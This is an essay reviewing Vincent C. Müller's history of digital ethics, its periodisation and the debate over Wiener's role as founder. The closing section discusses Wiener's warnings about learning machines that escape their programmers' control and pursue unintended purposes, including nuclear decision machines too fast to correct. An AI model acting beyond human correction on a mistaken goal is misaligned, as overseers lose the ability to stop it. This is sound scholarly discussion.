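# Vincent C. Müller's "The History of Digital Ethics": from Norbert Wiener to AI risk

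## What Müller's chapter argues

Digital ethics is the study of the ethical questions that digital technology raises. Some are old, such as who may read another person's letters, and others are recent, such as whether a program may decide who gets a loan. Vincent C. Müller's *The History of Digital Ethics* (2023) briefly traces how these questions came together into one field. It is the first chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics* (2023), edited by Carissa Véliz, in which philosophers cover thirty-seven topics with a special emphasis on AI. These range from trolling and sex robots to predictive policing and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe).

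Müller is a Humboldt Professor at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg, where he directs the Centre for Philosophy and AI Research (PAIR). PAIR's *Prof. Dr. Vincent Cornelius Müller* lists earlier posts at Eindhoven, Leeds, Oxford and Thessaloniki. *2025 Covey Award Winner* reports that the board of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP) honoured him for both his research and his part in organising the field.

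The chapter's dates matter because Müller writes so much about "now". He wrote it over 2021 and 2022, because one passage treats 2021 as the present, another treats 2022 as the present, and he last consulted his web sources in August 2022. Eindhoven's record of *The history of digital ethics* (2022) gives 19 December 2022 as the online publication date. The printed book followed in 2023, with the chapter on pages 3–19. Müller posted the text on the preprint server arXiv in August 2025, so readers could mistakenly think he wrote it after ChatGPT's release. When he writes that something would not have happened "even five years ago", he means about 2016.

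### A field that keeps changing its name

"Computer ethics" is the oldest name, in use from the late 1970s, and it focuses on computers and the people who build and run them. The name became dated because computers became less visible. Müller observes that until about 2010, anyone could recognise a computer as a physical box. Since then, computing has moved into phones, cars, televisions and homes, where people often do not notice it. Designers may even prefer this, since an unnoticed device can collect data undisturbed.

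"Information ethics" avoids tying the field to the machine. Luciano Floridi, the philosopher most closely associated with the name, proposed in 1999 to take information as the basic notion instead. But the name is then tied to a theory, and people who reject the theory will be uncomfortable using it. "Cyberethics" sounds like the 1990s, when going online still felt like entering a separate place. "Data ethics", which Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo discussed in 2016, suits a company that trades in personal profiles better than it suits a care robot. "Digital ethics", a title that Rafael Capurro used in 2010, is broad enough to cover all of these, and Müller uses it as his umbrella term.

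The term may become dated too. Müller reports that Deborah Johnson, who wrote the first computer ethics textbook, said in a 1999 talk that she expected computing to become so ordinary that nobody would need a special term for its ethics.

### Two guiding ideas

Müller builds his history on two ideas. The first is that technology drives ethics, because people run into problems when they use new devices, and philosophers then analyse those problems. The second is that many issues now considered "digital" are older than any digital device. He admits that these ideas are in tension, since a new machine cannot have caused a problem that existed before it.

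Technology can drive ethics even if the issues are older than computers, because it can change the size or urgency of an old problem. A clerk needs time to steam open one letter, but a computer can search a million messages almost instantly. Walter Maner, another early writer on computer ethics, defined its subject in 1980 as problems "aggravated, transformed or created by computer technology". Only "created" conflicts with the idea that the issues are older. How strongly one can say that technology drives ethics therefore depends on how many problems computers created, and Müller's three phases are the place to look for them.

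### Three phases

Müller's cases from pre-digital modernity include the Prussian postal order of 1712, which protected the privacy of letters. Postal officials handle the sealed letters of thousands of people and can open them, and their ruler may well want them to. Privacy is therefore an early theme, as is the power that information gives to whoever can gather it.

The American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published "The Right to Privacy" in 1890. They were alarmed by the popular press and by new cameras that could photograph people who weren't sitting still, and they argued that the law should recognise a right to be let alone. Müller counts their article among the most cited works in digital ethics to this day, although it is half a century older than the electronic computer. The article is strong evidence that digital issues predate digital technology. It is also evidence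 that technology drives ethics, since Warren and Brandeis were responding partly to the new cameras.

Digital modernity lasted from the first digital computers of the 1940s to about 1980. Computers were room-sized mainframes in universities, government offices and large firms, and hardly anyone except specialist staff used them. Müller describes the phase as one of digital technology but analogue lives. Digital ethics was therefore mostly for specialists, and engineers' existing codes of conduct were an obvious model for it.

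The larger worries of the period came from elsewhere. Laboratory research had led to an atomic bomb that could destroy a city, which made scientists' responsibility a public question. In 1972 *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome, used a computer model to project population, industry and natural resources, and warned of collapse if growth continued unchecked. Müller finds three themes becoming more prominent in these decades: professional responsibility, control through information and machinery (a concern of the mathematician Norbert Wiener), and the long-term impact of technology.

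The bomb and the exhaustion of resources are slightly odd milestones in a history of digital ethics, because neither is a digital problem. They make sense if Müller's claim is about technology at large. In that case, much of the long-term concern in computer ethics came from physics and ecology, and less of it from anything computers had done by then. This counts against the simplest version of the story, in which each digital advance leads to its own ethics.

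Müller calls the period from 1980 to the time of writing digital post-modernity, the phase of digital lives. The term has nothing to do with postmodern art or theory. To show how lives became digital, he follows a typical university student in a wealthy European country. In the early 1980s the student would see a personal computer only in a business. By the end of the decade the student would probably own one, but it would have no network connection off campus. The student moved data on floppy disks, which held 360 kilobytes at first and 1.44 megabytes later.

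After 1990, a modem could connect a computer over a telephone line to a service such as CompuServe or AOL, mainly to reach other customers of the same service. The first web page went online in 1990, but institutions commonly had pages only in the late 1990s. Students wrote essays on electric typewriters or university computers until about 2000, and often later. Home computers with an internet connection became common after 2000, and connections that were always on and fast enough for video became common by about 2010. Around 2015, the typical student had a smartphone and used it mostly for things other than calls. Online teaching by video became practical around 2020, when the pandemic made it necessary.

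This phase adds digital life itself as a subject, including online relationships, fake news, social networks and nudging. The field also takes in questions specific to AI and robots, such as automated decisions, bias and autonomous systems. Privacy returns as an issue on a much larger scale, because so much of life now produces data that companies trade.

### Do the periods hold?

Müller's example of a student fits poorly with his dates. He defines digital post-modernity by people's digital lives, so it can hardly have begun in 1980, as he says it did. He names three turning points in the student's life before the time of writing: a computer of one's own around 1990, the web around 1995 and the smartphone around 2015. Someone who typed an essay on an electric typewriter in 1998 was leading a largely analogue life, perhaps with a computer somewhere in it. Lives became digital between ten and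 thirty-five years after 1980, depending on which turning point one finds decisive.

Müller divides the years differently in the chapter's introduction, so it does not settle the matter. He adds to the confusion by mistakenly writing that "digital natives", people who grew up with digital technology, were born after about 1980 and began arriving at university around 2020. They would have begun arriving around 2000.

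Computer ethics became a discipline around 1980. Personal computers moved from laboratories into offices and homes, and within a few years the field had a textbook and several anthologies. Müller thinks the timing was not a coincidence. But the 1980 boundary marks a change in ethics, while its label describes a change in daily life that came later. This makes it hard to use the phases as evidence that technology drives ethics, because a historian who divides the periods where the ethics changed will necessarily find that it differs between them.

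Apart from the periods, though, the student's timeline supports the claim rather well. Personal computers spread in the 1980s, and ethics started to enter computer science degrees in the 1990s. Smartphones became normal around 2015, and a few years later a handbook was full of chapters on digital life. Both times the technology came first and the ethics followed within a decade or so. Technology was probably not the only cause. As Müller notes, once a degree includes ethics, it creates demand for teachers and textbooks, and a field can grow on that demand for some time without any new device. Two such sequences are not much evidence for a general law, but they are better evidence than three named epochs.

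The choice of a student also affects the dates. A life can become digital when a person owns a device, but also when someone else's machine holds a record of them, which happened earlier. In the 1970s, a bank or government office could keep a person's file on a mainframe, and an error in the file could harm someone who had never used a computer. By that measure, lives started to become digital before 1980, during the phase that Müller calls analogue. For a student in a poorer country, the dates would be later.

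Some of the ethics came before the technology. In a 1964 essay that Müller himself mentions, Hilary Putnam wrote about the relationship between humans and robots, at a time when no existing robot gave anyone a practical reason to do so. Müller returns to the general difficulty in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (first published in 2020, revised in 2026), where he wonders how much of the philosophy and ethics of AI is about AI and how much is about an imagined technology. Imagined machines can evidently prompt philosophical work too. If they count as technology, the claim that technology drives ethics becomes much weaker, because the ethics may be a response to a novel or a forecast.

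Müller's history is mostly about how technology creates new ethical problems, rather than how it changes moral attitudes. His one example of a change in attitudes is that digital natives do not worry about privacy in the way older generations do. He says only that this "may" be one of the few such cases, and he cites no survey for it. He also puts the general claim more cautiously in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he says that technology drives applied ethics "to some extent" because new problems appear when a new kind of system comes out. The history can support this weaker claim, but it does not support the idea that new machines regularly change what people think is right.

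### Import as well as export

Müller argues that traditional philosophy typically takes up a problem because philosophers have discussed it before, such as whether Leibniz or Locke was right about the origin of ideas. In digital ethics, a problem should also be philosophically interesting, but its relevance matters more, and people in another field often notice it first. Müller wants philosophers to work on cases where people really do not know what the right thing to do is. He criticizes the "policing" he finds in early professional ethics, which checked that everyone behaved and usually came too late.

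Müller argues that philosophers should both export their expertise to practical debates and import insights from those debates to use on philosophy's own questions. The familiar picture of applied ethics includes only the export, in which a philosopher hands a finished theory to engineers. Müller has a strategic reason for wanting both, since he thinks digital ethics will secure a place within philosophy only if it can shed light on traditional issues. He even claims that reflection on digital technology contributes to all four of Kant's main questions: what one can know, what one should do, what one may hope for, and what the human being is. He develops only one example to support this large claim.

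The example is the question of when an artificial agent is truly an agent, responsible for what it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a moral agent in the full sense knows about the world, can act in it, can act for reasons (especially on preferences it has reflected on), and can feel suffering or joy. Philosophers have mostly studied agency in human beings. Normal adults generally have all of these traits, so it is hard to tell from observing people which ones matter for responsibility. An engineer, however, can build a system with only some of them. This is presumably what Müller has in mind when he writes that philosophers can now draw evidence from experiments with making things, and not only from passive observation.

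The philosopher James Moor's classification of "ethical agents", which Müller discusses in the same entry, shows what such an import might look like. He counts four kinds of things as ethical agents, each in a different sense. A robot jockey has ethical effects simply because people use it. A safe autopilot has ethical considerations built into its design. A program that estimates utility by formal methods works with such considerations explicitly. An average adult human can make ethical judgements and justify them. Philosophers had less reason to separate these senses when humans were the only candidates.

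Responsibility for harm is the harder case. Robert Sparrow suggested in 2007 that when an autonomous weapon kills, neither a human nor the machine may be responsible, which the literature calls a "responsibility gap". One response is to keep a human in meaningful control, so that the usual rules still apply. In 2016, Thomas Simpson and Müller instead questioned the assumption that someone is responsible for every event, and proposed that the real issue may be how the risk is distributed among people. That would be a genuine import, since the assumption concerns responsibility in general, not machines in particular.

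It is less clear whether AI was needed to get there. Shared responsibility is ordinary. For example, a car's maker, its driver, its mechanic and the road authority each answer for part of what happens. In the 2026 entry, Müller leaves open whether AI systems challenge the way people allocate responsibility or only cause temporary confusion. If they only cause confusion, there is much less to import from the one example he chose.

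## Where digital ethics began and whether it is a separate field

Müller names no founder of digital ethics and says the field grew out of engineers' codes of conduct and then out of university courses. In the best-known rival history, Terrell Bynum, a philosopher at Southern Connecticut State University, holds that the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded the field in the 1940s while helping to design an anti-aircraft gun.

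### Bynum's case for Wiener

The gun had to track a fast aeroplane, work out where it was heading and pass the result to the firing mechanism. This work led Wiener to cybernetics, his science of control and communication in animals and machines. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, Bynum argues that the work also led him to an ethics, which he set out mainly in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). Wiener never named this ethics, and Bynum pieces it together from scattered passages.

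Wiener's account starts with human nature. He thought of a living thing as a pattern that persists while matter flows through it, like a whirlpool in a river. He contrasted ants, whose rigid bodies limit what they can learn, with human beings, who may spend almost half a lifetime learning. Bynum reads this as an account of the purpose of human life, in which people flourish by using their capacity to learn, adapt and choose, whether as nurses, musicians or soldiers. In *Norbert Wiener’s Vision*, he finds this strikingly close to Aristotle, though he knows of no evidence that Wiener drew on Aristotle. Many philosophers would want a further argument, since the body's abilities do not settle the purpose of a life.

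People can flourish only if their society lets them, so Wiener stated several "great principles of justice", which Bynum named. Freedom means that each person can fully develop their human possibilities. Equality means that what is just between two people stays just if they swap places. Benevolence is goodwill toward all of humanity. Because states can be despotic, Wiener added that a community should use no more compulsion than its existence requires.

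Bynum also finds a method for new cases. One states the question, clarifies any vague terms and applies the existing laws and customs of a reasonably just society. If these do not settle the matter, one turns to human purpose and the principles of justice, and looks for the answer that best fits the society's traditions. Bynum's fullest example is the automatic factory, in which a computer with sensors and mechanical arms replaces both assembly workers and clerks. Wiener thought the owners might get rich at the workers' expense. He met union leaders, managers and policymakers to discuss new rules before such factories existed.

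Bynum's account of Wiener's method is the weakest part of his reconstruction. Wiener never described his procedure, so Bynum describes it in terms borrowed from a 1985 essay by James Moor. It is therefore unsurprising that Wiener seems to anticipate Moor. Bynum also concedes that many passages in Wiener's book are "disappointingly sketchy", and that Wiener is often casual where one wants him to be rigorous.

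The topics Wiener covered are better evidence, because they don't depend on anyone's later vocabulary. Between 1948 and 1963 he wrote about unemployment, computer security, technology for disabled people, remote work, the responsibilities of engineers and the merging of bodies with machines. Fifty years later, computer ethicists were still working on all of these topics.

### Müller's case for professional codes

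Müller starts with the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, which adopted principles of professional conduct in 1912. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer scientists, adopted guidelines in 1966. Donn Parker, who studied computer crime, published "Rules of Ethics in Information Processing" in the ACM's journal in 1968 and kept urging his colleagues to take up the subject. Bynum (2000), in *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics*, dates the ACM's code to 1973, after work by a committee that Parker headed. The two dates probably don't conflict, since Müller is dating the earlier guidelines.

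Parker also had evidence that the profession needed help. In 1977 he asked trained professionals, most of them from computing, to judge 47 invented cases. In one, a police file clerk gives a company the arrest records of its new employees as a favour. Nine of the 33 people who analysed this case saw no ethical issue in it. Maner (1996), in *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology*, reports the study and thinks that such worries later persuaded accreditation boards to demand more ethics in computing degrees.

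Early teaching materials also fit Müller's account. Deborah Johnson and John Snapper's 1985 anthology, *Ethical Issues in the Use of Computers*, opens with eight essays on codes of conduct, according to Joho the Blog's *Computer Ethics 1985*.

Müller's chapter gives Wiener two quotations and a few linking sentences under the heading "Control". The same section also covers the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who asked in 1968 how individuals could stay free of "anonymous powers" in a computerised world, and who wanted a Hippocratic oath for scientists.

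Müller writes that the first discussions of ethics and computers were about how computing professionals should behave, but his own dates contradict this. Wiener's books came out in 1948 and 1950, well before the ACM's guidelines, and the code of 1912 is older than the electronic computer. The link between that code and computing is also weaker than a list of codes suggests. Müller notes that the American electrical and telephone industries won an exemption from the rule that engineers must hold a licence, and he suspects this helps explain why computer scientists often don't feel bound by an engineer's ethos.

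### Stating the questions or starting the work

The two accounts conflict only if "founding" means the same thing in both. A person can found a field by being the first to state its questions, or by causing other people to work on them. Bynum's case for Wiener as founder is good in the first sense but poor in the second, where Bynum himself provides most of the evidence against it.

Bynum writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Wiener apparently did not see himself as creating a branch of ethics, and that Walter Maner did not know Wiener's work on the subject when he proposed a new field called "computer ethics" in 1976. In his short history, Bynum describes the area as nearly undeveloped until the mid-1960s and attributes the neglect to Wiener being far ahead of everyone else. Perhaps he was, but then he did not cause what came later. Maner, who had reached the idea without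 Wiener, still wrote in 1996 that Wiener would be pleased to see his work "bearing late fruit".

The causal test is also awkward for Müller. Maner was teaching medical ethics at Old Dominion University when he noticed that cases became more complicated, or changed altogether, once a computer was involved. He modeled his work on medical and business ethics, not the engineers' codes. Bynum attended one of Maner's workshops in 1978, helped him publish a teaching kit in 1980, and, as editor of the journal *Metaphilosophy*, launched the essay competition that Moor won. One can trace this chain from person to person back to a medical ethics class. Codes of conduct gave the new courses some of their material and mattered more to Johnson than to Maner.

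"Precursor" therefore describes Wiener better than "founder" does. Bynum may have held a similar view early on. His 1982 newspaper article on computer ethics was titled *A Discipline in its Infancy*, which fits a field that began in the 1970s, although the newspaper may have chosen the headline.

Other historians start elsewhere. Capurro (2013), in *Information Ethics*, starts with free speech in the Greek city-state and continues through the printing press and the Enlightenment's attacks on censorship. This is a history of communication, in which computers appear late. Simone Casiraghi's *Anything New under the Sun?* (2023) covers the institutions of AI ethics, especially in the European Union, and compares them with earlier waves of bioethics and technology assessment. He attributes these institutions less to new machines than to governments that wanted more control over research and more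 public trust in it. At least for committees and guidelines, this is an alternative to Müller's view that technology drives ethics.

### Who first used the name

Müller thinks Johnson was probably the first to use the term "computer ethics", in a 1978 article for *Professional Engineer*, and he compares this with Maner's 1980 teaching kit. The comparison is unfair to Maner, because he had already self-published the kit in 1978 and the 1980 version was a reissue. Maner says he coined the term in 1976 and was teaching a course on the subject soon after autumn 1977. He and Johnson worked in the same philosophy department and discussed his proposed field there, so she could easily have got the term from him.

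Maner very likely used the term first, though the evidence is his own recollection and the account of his collaborator, Bynum. Both published something in 1978, and the year alone does not show whose came first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computer and Information Ethics* adds that Maner considered "information ethics" but rejected it because his students were computer scientists.

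### Do computers create new moral problems?

Maner and Johnson disagreed from the start about what the name covered. Maner thought computers sometimes create entirely new ethical problems, while Johnson thought they create new versions of old ones.

Maner proposes that a problem is unique to computing if it depends on a property that only computers have, and if no other machine provides an analogy from which people can readily transfer their moral intuitions. One of his examples is a hospital computer in Washington, D.C., that counted the days since 1 January 1900 in a unit of memory that could hold no number above 32,767. On 19 September 1989 the count reached 32,768 and the whole system broke down. A car's odometer can also run out of digits, but this doesn't affect the brakes. In another example, a thief makes $6,000 a year by taking half a cent a month from each of 100,000 bank accounts,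 and no customer loses enough to care. A heating-oil dealer could cheat every customer of a cup of oil, but the extra metering might cost more than the oil was worth.

These are new ways for things to go wrong, but they are probably not new moral problems. People knew long before 1989 that engineers should test equipment that patients depend on. Moor (1985), in *What Is Computer Ethics?*, calls a similar bank theft "an ordinary case of stealing". Johnson (2001), in *Computer Ethics*, points out that most arguments for uniqueness show that the technology is unique and then wrongly assume that the ethical issues must be unique too.

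Maner's best example is copied software. Someone who copies a program gets a perfect version, and the owner still has the original. Ordinary theft deprives somebody of something, so one has to decide whether copying is theft at all. Johnson agrees that the question of who may own software is new, but classes it as a new species of an old question about property. Here they mostly disagree about whether a new species of an old problem counts as a separate problem.

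The count matters little, because Maner himself says the field is justified even if computers only transform some problems so much that people need to study them separately. Johnson could accept most of that. The greater threat to the field's independence is that, as Maner admits, its members had not assembled a critical mass of core issues to define it after fifteen years.

### Moor's policy vacuums

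Maner ends with a puzzle from Donald Gotterbarn, who wanted computer ethics to be a professional ethics. The printing press, the locomotive and the tractor all changed society, yet nobody teaches a separate ethics for any of them, so why should there be one for computers?

Moor had already offered an answer. A computer is "logically malleable", which means that people can shape it to do anything they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and logical operations. It is therefore useful in more places than a tractor is, including banks, hospitals, polling stations and missile bases. Computers keep giving people new options for which they have no rules, or only inadequate ones, and Moor calls this a policy vacuum. Stealing office computers doesn't create a policy vacuum, because everyone knows which rule applies.

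Moor's main case is the protection of software. Nobody can write a sensible policy to fill this gap in the law until someone has cleared up what he calls a conceptual muddle. If a program is the expression of an idea, as a novel is, copyright seems right. If it is a process, a patent seems right. If it is only an algorithm, perhaps nobody should own it. One also has to decide whether the version a machine reads is a copy of the version the programmer wrote.

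Johnson adopts this framework in her textbook and takes the case further. She argues that the courts had no existing correct answer to find, and that lawyers and judges partly decided what software is when they applied copyright to programs, and later patents to some of them. She also warns that people who simply extend old rules to new technology may miss what is good about it. For example, anyone can pass on software without the original owner losing it. These views make her less conservative than her side of the argument with Maner suggests.

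Maner objects that policy vacuums are temporary, and that hard cases may come from conflicting policies. The software case somewhat supports him, because copyright and patent law both existed and the difficulty was choosing between them. Moor's definition covers inadequate policies as well as missing ones, so his theory survives the objection, though "vacuum" is then an imprecise name for it.

### Floridi's information ethics

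Luciano Floridi made a much bolder claim for the field. He treats everything that exists as an informational object, a package of data and the operations it can perform. These objects include people, rivers, companies and computer files, and together they make up the "infosphere". He calls damage to such an object "entropy", meaning loss or corruption rather than the quantity physicists measure. Under his principles, people should not cause entropy, should prevent and remove it, and should help informational objects flourish.

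Floridi's theory starts from whatever is damaged, whereas most ethical theories start from the person who acts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he means it to supplement theories such as utilitarianism, not replace them. It holds that every object has at least minimal worth, which other considerations can override.

The main objection to Floridi's view is that nobody has shown why existing should be enough to give a thing moral worth. Kenneth Himma argued in 2004 that Floridi's arguments for this claim are insufficient and that ordinary moral intuitions count against it. Philip Brey, in 2008, also found no convincing argument that everything has intrinsic value, and proposed that many objects deserve respect because of what they mean or could mean to persons. A computer virus, for example, is a well-organised informational object, so on Floridi's view there is some small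 reason not to delete it. Floridi can reply that the virus's harm easily outweighs this reason, but most people would say there was no such reason to begin with. Capurro remarks that this approach eventually turns into metaphysics.

Müller barely discusses any of this. He cites Floridi mainly for the field's names, remarks that the notion of information needs explaining, and notes Floridi's professorship at Oxford. He never mentions the infosphere. A short chapter has to leave something out, but this is an odd omission for Müller, who wants digital ethics to bring insights back into philosophy. Floridi's theory is probably the field's most ambitious attempt to do that, and discussing it would have been instructive even if it fails.

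### Absorbed or reconfigured?

The disagreement over whether computers raise new ethical problems led to different forecasts for the field. If computers only give old problems a new form, computer ethics should become part of ordinary ethics once computers are familiar, as Johnson forecast in 1999. Bynum contrasts her with Krystyna Górniak-Kocikowska, who predicted in 1995 that computer ethics would grow into a global ethic and replace the theories of Bentham and Kant.

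In 2001, Moor took a position between them. He expected work in computer ethics to leave ethical theory "recognizable but reconfigured", and he expected people to keep speaking of computer ethics even after the devices were hidden in walls and clothes. Müller agrees with Moor about theory but takes the danger of absorption seriously.

So far the field has not dissolved. In his 2026 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Müller estimates that more literature on the ethics of AI and robotics has probably appeared since early 2020 than in all the years before. The old name has faded, but newer ones such as "AI ethics" have taken its place. There is less evidence of reconfiguration. Müller says in the same entry that the ethics of AI and robotics probably still lacks a settled scope, method or set of canonical works, and such a field is unlikely to have changed ethical theory much. However,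 Moor was writing about the coming century, so this could still happen.

### Standing among philosophers

Müller complains that philosophers look down on practical fields. As evidence, he says that as far as he can tell, no paper on digital ethics has ever appeared in journals such as *The Journal of Philosophy*, *Mind*, *The Philosophical Review*, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* or *Ethics*.

Müller's "no paper" claim was already false when the chapter came out. Brian Hedden's "On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness", which appeared in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 2021, is a work of digital ethics. Hedden argues that most of the statistical tests proposed for fair predictive algorithms are not requirements of fairness. Müller's own bibliography includes an older candidate, Hilary Putnam's 1964 essay on robots, which he cites from a later collection but which first appeared in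 *The Journal of Philosophy*. It is mostly about whether a robot could be conscious, but it also raises the question of robots' civil rights. Two papers in almost sixty years would still be very few, so Müller's complaint still holds.

Müller also reports that, as of 2020, the average article in *Mind* received two citations within four years, while the average article in *Minds and Machines*, a specialist journal on computing and philosophy, received three. The comparison shows that the field had readers without the help of the leading journals, but it is a poor measure of quality, because authors in a fast-growing field have more new papers in which to cite each other.

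In 2026 Müller wrote that mainstream philosophical journals that used to ignore AI and computing now publish papers on them. He presents this as a change of the last few years, and Hedden's article suggests that it had begun while he was still writing the chapter. This is good for the field's standing, but it doesn't favour Moor's forecast over Johnson's. We would also expect a general journal of moral and political philosophy to publish a paper on algorithmic fairness if computer ethics were turning into ordinary ethics, as Johnson predicted.

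## The danger Wiener described and how AI risk entered the field

Müller writes that Wiener "had warned of AI even before the term was coined". The term dates from 1955, when four researchers used it in a proposal for a summer conference at Dartmouth College. Wiener could have been warning of misuse or of loss of control. Misuse is when people turn machines against other people, as when a government uses a computer to track its critics. Loss of control is when a machine acts on a purpose its makers did not intend and they cannot correct it in time.

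Misuse and loss of control call for different precautions. A tyrant can misuse an obedient machine, and a machine with the wrong purpose can do harm even if its owner is kind. Neither danger is necessarily smaller. In his 2026 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Müller mentions an argument that either could threaten humanity's survival.

The chapter quotes Wiener twice, once on automatic machinery in general and once on misuse. Wiener also wrote about loss of control, most fully in a 1960 article that Müller never mentions.

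### The automatic factory

The first quotation comes from the introduction to Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948), which he dated November 1947. Wiener had realised that a fast computer could do more than arithmetic, because it could also take readings from thermometers or photoelectric cells, drive motors, and use gauges to check what the motors had done. He thought engineers could already use such parts to build machines of almost any complexity, and he saw in them a new potential "for good and for evil".

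Müller comments that the atomic bomb was a starting point for Wiener's critical view of technology, but in the passage Müller quotes, Wiener writes that the thought came to him "long before Nagasaki". The bomb gave him a comparison that readers in 1948 would understand. It probably also made him gloomier about who would get the new machines, since he regrets having to hand them over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima".

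The danger Wiener describes is mostly economic. Samuel Butler, the English novelist, had suggested in an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper that machines might come to rule over people. Wiener writes that automation makes this dominance an immediate and "non-metaphorical problem", but he then discusses wages rather than loss of control. He argues that automatic machines do the work of slaves, and that workers who compete with slaves have to accept a slave's conditions. No American labourer could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. Wiener expected computers to replace routine thinking as the steam shovel had replaced digging by hand, eventually leaving the average person with nothing to sell that anyone would pay for.

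He also feared that the new science would concentrate power, which he thought always ends up with the most unscrupulous people. He thought refusing to develop it would only leave the work to the worst engineers. Some of his colleagues hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh the harm, which he called "a very slight hope". The machines he feared do what their owners want, so the danger is closer to misuse than to loss of control, although a factory owner who automates need not wish anyone harm.

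### Dubarle's governing machine

In the second quotation, from *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) was responding to a review of *Cybernetics* by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar. The review appeared in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, about two months after the book. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, describes Dubarle as a theologian with a passion for logic, and points out that hardly any real computers existed at the time, and certainly none in France. Dubarle nevertheless thought that the new machines probably mattered more than nuclear energy and the bomb. He grouped calculators with anti-aircraft predictors, chess machines and machines for running a bank, because all of them turn information into knowledge or decisions.

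Dubarle then imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. It would collect data on production and markets, combine them with the average psychology of human beings, and predict how a situation would most likely develop. A state that owned one would be the best-informed player in every human game and could beat any other player by offering a choice between immediate ruin and planned cooperation.

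Dubarle did not expect the machine soon, because people react to what happens in the game and so change its rules. He cited the failure of the Gallup poll in the 1948 American election as an example. He thought predictions would be stable only if most people were ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit them, or willingly handed their decisions to a privileged few. He feared a world state that kept the masses statistically happy through deliberate injustice, a world "worse than hell for every clear mind".

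Wiener replies that he does not fear that the machine will gain power over humanity by itself, because it is "far too crude and imperfect" to show even a thousandth of a human being's independent, purposeful behaviour. Müller quotes the passage that follows, in which Wiener says the real danger is that some people may use such machines to control the rest. Müller accurately introduces it as a warning of manipulation. But he leaves out Wiener's denial, so a reader who knows the present debate could easily take the passage as an early warning about machines that escape control.

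Much of the passage is about people rather than computers. Wiener also feared leaders who control people through political techniques as narrow as if a machine had designed them. He thought something like Dubarle's machine was already at work on both sides of the Cold War, in groups of men who made policy mechanically with the help of game theory.

Wiener limits his denial to the present. He says the machine's weakness has saved people "so far", because it cannot "yet" handle the great range of possibilities in human life. He also plays down Butler's statements, now calling them incisive figures of speech.

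### The Monkey's Paw and the djinnee

A few pages later, Wiener comes much closer to describing loss of control. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes on a talisman for money and gets it as compensation from the factory where his son has just died in an accident. Wiener compares the talisman to a decision-making machine that cannot learn and follows instructions completely literally. He compares a machine that can learn to the djinnee in the *Arabian Nights*, whom a fisherman frees from a bottle and who then wants to kill him. Wiener writes that such a machine "will in no way be obliged" to decide as people would have decided, or even in a way they would accept.

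He makes the point more technically using chess. A designer can build the rules into a learning machine as constraints, which it cannot break, or as preferences, which it can unlearn. If the rules of chess are only preferences, the machine may start doing something else entirely without notice.

Wiener still puts the responsibility on people. In his view, anyone who passes a hard decision to a machine must know the principles it will use. He also applies both stories to armies and corporations, where people can follow a bad instruction as faithfully as a machine does. His two dangers overlap in practice, since a government that misuses a machine may also be unable to control it.

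These passages follow the 1954 revision of the book, while Müller cites the 1950 edition. His quotation has "the rest of the race" where the revision has "the rest of the human race". Steve Heims, who introduced a 1989 reprint, finds the second edition more philosophical and less political than the first, which Wiener had called "a protest against this inhuman use of human beings". The revision therefore probably did not introduce the emphasis on misuse. The passages on learning machines show what Wiener thought by 1954, but not necessarily what he thought in 1950.

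### The argument of 1960

Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) is mainly about loss of control. The article appeared in *Science* and came from a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959. He starts by rejecting the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it. He also rejects what people often infer from this, that they can always interfere with a machine and change what it does.

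Wiener's evidence is a program that played checkers. A simple game-playing machine scores each possible move on factors its programmer has chosen, such as pieces gained or freedom to move, each with a fixed weight. A learning machine can change the weights. Between games, it reviews the record and works out which weights fit the games that were won better than the games that were lost. Wiener reports that IBM had developed such machines and that they could clearly outplay their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

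Wiener concludes that game-playing machines escape the "completely effective control" of the person who made them. This is true only in a narrow sense. The programmer could no longer foresee or match the machine's play, but could still switch it off, and the machine could do nothing except play checkers. It also played the endgame clumsily because it used the same strategy at every stage.

Wiener grants that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task. To prevent a disaster, they need information about what the machine is doing as well as the power to stop it. He compares people who lack this information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly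 drowns. Wiener remarks that the boy might have drowned even if the right spell had been somewhere in his master's library, because finding it would have taken time.

Wiener then turns to the machine's purpose. In his example, an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This can happen even if the factory cannot learn and is no cleverer than its owner, because he wanted profit but programmed it to maximize production. The mistake is also relatively easy to detect, since he could have checked the warehouse.

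Mistakes would be much harder to recover from if a machine decided when to launch nuclear weapons. Wiener thought it quite possible that armies would use learning machines for this. They would have to train the machines on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points but sacrifice the country's survival. It would also act too fast for people to correct it. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they must make certain beforehand that its purpose is the one they "really desire".

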